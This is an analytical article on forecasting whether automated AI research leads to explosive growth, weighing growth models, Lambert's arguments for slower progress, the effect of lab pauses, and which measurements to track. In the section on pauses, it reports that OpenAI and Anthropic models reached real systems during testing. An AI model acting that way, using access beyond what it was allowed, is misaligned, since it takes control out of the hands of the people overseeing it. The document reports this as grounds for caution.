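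*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, models how automation strengthens two kinds of feedback across many sectors. Discoveries in one sector make research more productive in another, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas even when neither would alone. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

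Growth of this kind can look ordinary for a long time. Suppose output takes ten years to double, and each later doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before. Over the first decade, this is the same as steady growth of about 7 per cent a year. Output reaches 4 times its original level after 17 years, 8 times after 22 and 32 times after 28. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a slow start is weak evidence against a takeoff. The model does not represent memory or harnesses separately. They fit into it most naturally as ways to carry gains between sectors, as when a coding tool that AI researchers built also speeds up genome analysis.

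Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues that growth will be slower. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he expects large and disruptive improvements in the next few years, but thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He gives three reasons.

He argues that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. They are good at improving one number, as Karpathy's autoresearch program does, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also remembers that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job.

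Lambert expects diminishing returns from running more agents as well. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. Suppose a problem has 100 promising approaches and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will cover about 10 of them, and 100 agents will cover about 63. Adding another 900 agents will cover nearly all of the remaining 37.

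A harness can remove part of this loss by giving the agents a shared record of which approaches others have taken, so that 100 agents can cover all 100 approaches. More agents then add nothing until somebody thinks of a new approach, because the record only prevents duplication. Similarly, Lambert expects better infrastructure to bring fixed improvements in how many experiments a laboratory can run.

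His last reason is that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute. He considers this friction small but permanent.

These are an experienced practitioner's judgements, and Lambert doesn't measure the frictions. Whether progress is "linear" also depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a straight line on that index means exponential growth in efficiency. Lambert could therefore be right that the chart is linear even if the underlying progress compounds.

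Lambert and Clark disagree partly because they define "recursive self-improvement" differently. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that Lambert reserves the term for growth faster than exponential, while a definition Clark co-wrote requires full autonomy. AI could meet Clark's definition in 2028 and never meet Lambert's. METR says it can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

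### What pauses do to the pace

All these forecasts assume that companies use their systems as fast as they can, but in 2026 some companies deliberately paused parts of their work. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during testing, which could give a company reason to pause. Clark describes a longer-term reason, which is that errors in a method for keeping AI safe could build up from one generation to the next. A method that is 99.9 per cent accurate would be only about 95 per cent accurate after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500. Laboratories would need time between generations to find and repair the errors.

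A pause makes acceleration harder to detect. METR found that Anthropic's models were gaining about 29 points a year on the company's version of the index. Suppose the underlying pace rises by a fifth, to 35 points a year, but the company stops for two months. Its models then gain

$$35 \times \frac{10}{12} \approx 29$$

points, the same as before. Someone who looked only at the yearly scores would conclude that progress had stopped accelerating. Analysts can correct for this if companies publish what they paused and for how long.

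The effect of a pause on harnesses depends on what the pause covers. If a company stops training but lets its existing models keep working, agents can go on improving tools and skill files. Progress then depends more on the harness, the part of the system where gains tend to shrink fastest. If the pause also covers the use of tools, that work stops too. In either case, a pause by one company slows the field only to the extent that others don't make up for the lost work.

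### Signs to look for

The three outcomes should leave different traces:

| Measurement | One-time speed-up | Uneven boom | Broad takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain of new models, with compute and staff held constant | Jumps, then levels off or falls | Keeps rising on tasks with automatic checks, but not on others | Keeps rising on most kinds of task |
| Time from an idea to an independently confirmed result | Falls once | Falls sharply in mathematics and software, little in biology | Keeps falling in most fields |
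| Use of new results by other researchers | Rises once | Rises in a few fields | Keeps rising in most fields |

Rising investment will make it difficult to hold inputs constant when measuring growth in scientific output. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, has computing power from Google and plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. One solution is to measure, every few months, how much a laboratory achieves with a fixed amount of compute and staff time.

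A laboratory could test harnesses separately by freezing one model for a year, letting agents improve its harness in four rounds with equal budgets, and scoring each version on new research problems. If the gains grew from round to round, that would be evidence of compounding in the harness itself, especially if versions built in one field also worked in another. Shrinking gains would point to a one-time speed-up from harness improvements.

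The fields that matter most for a broad takeoff will be the last to show one. A drug that an agent proposes in 2027 may still be in trials in the 2030s, so an unchanged number of new medicines in 2029 would be weak evidence for or against a takeoff. Laboratories could instead track earlier measures, such as how many experiments they run for each finding that another laboratory confirms. If AI is improving the choice of experiments in biology, that number should fall years before any resulting drug reaches patients.
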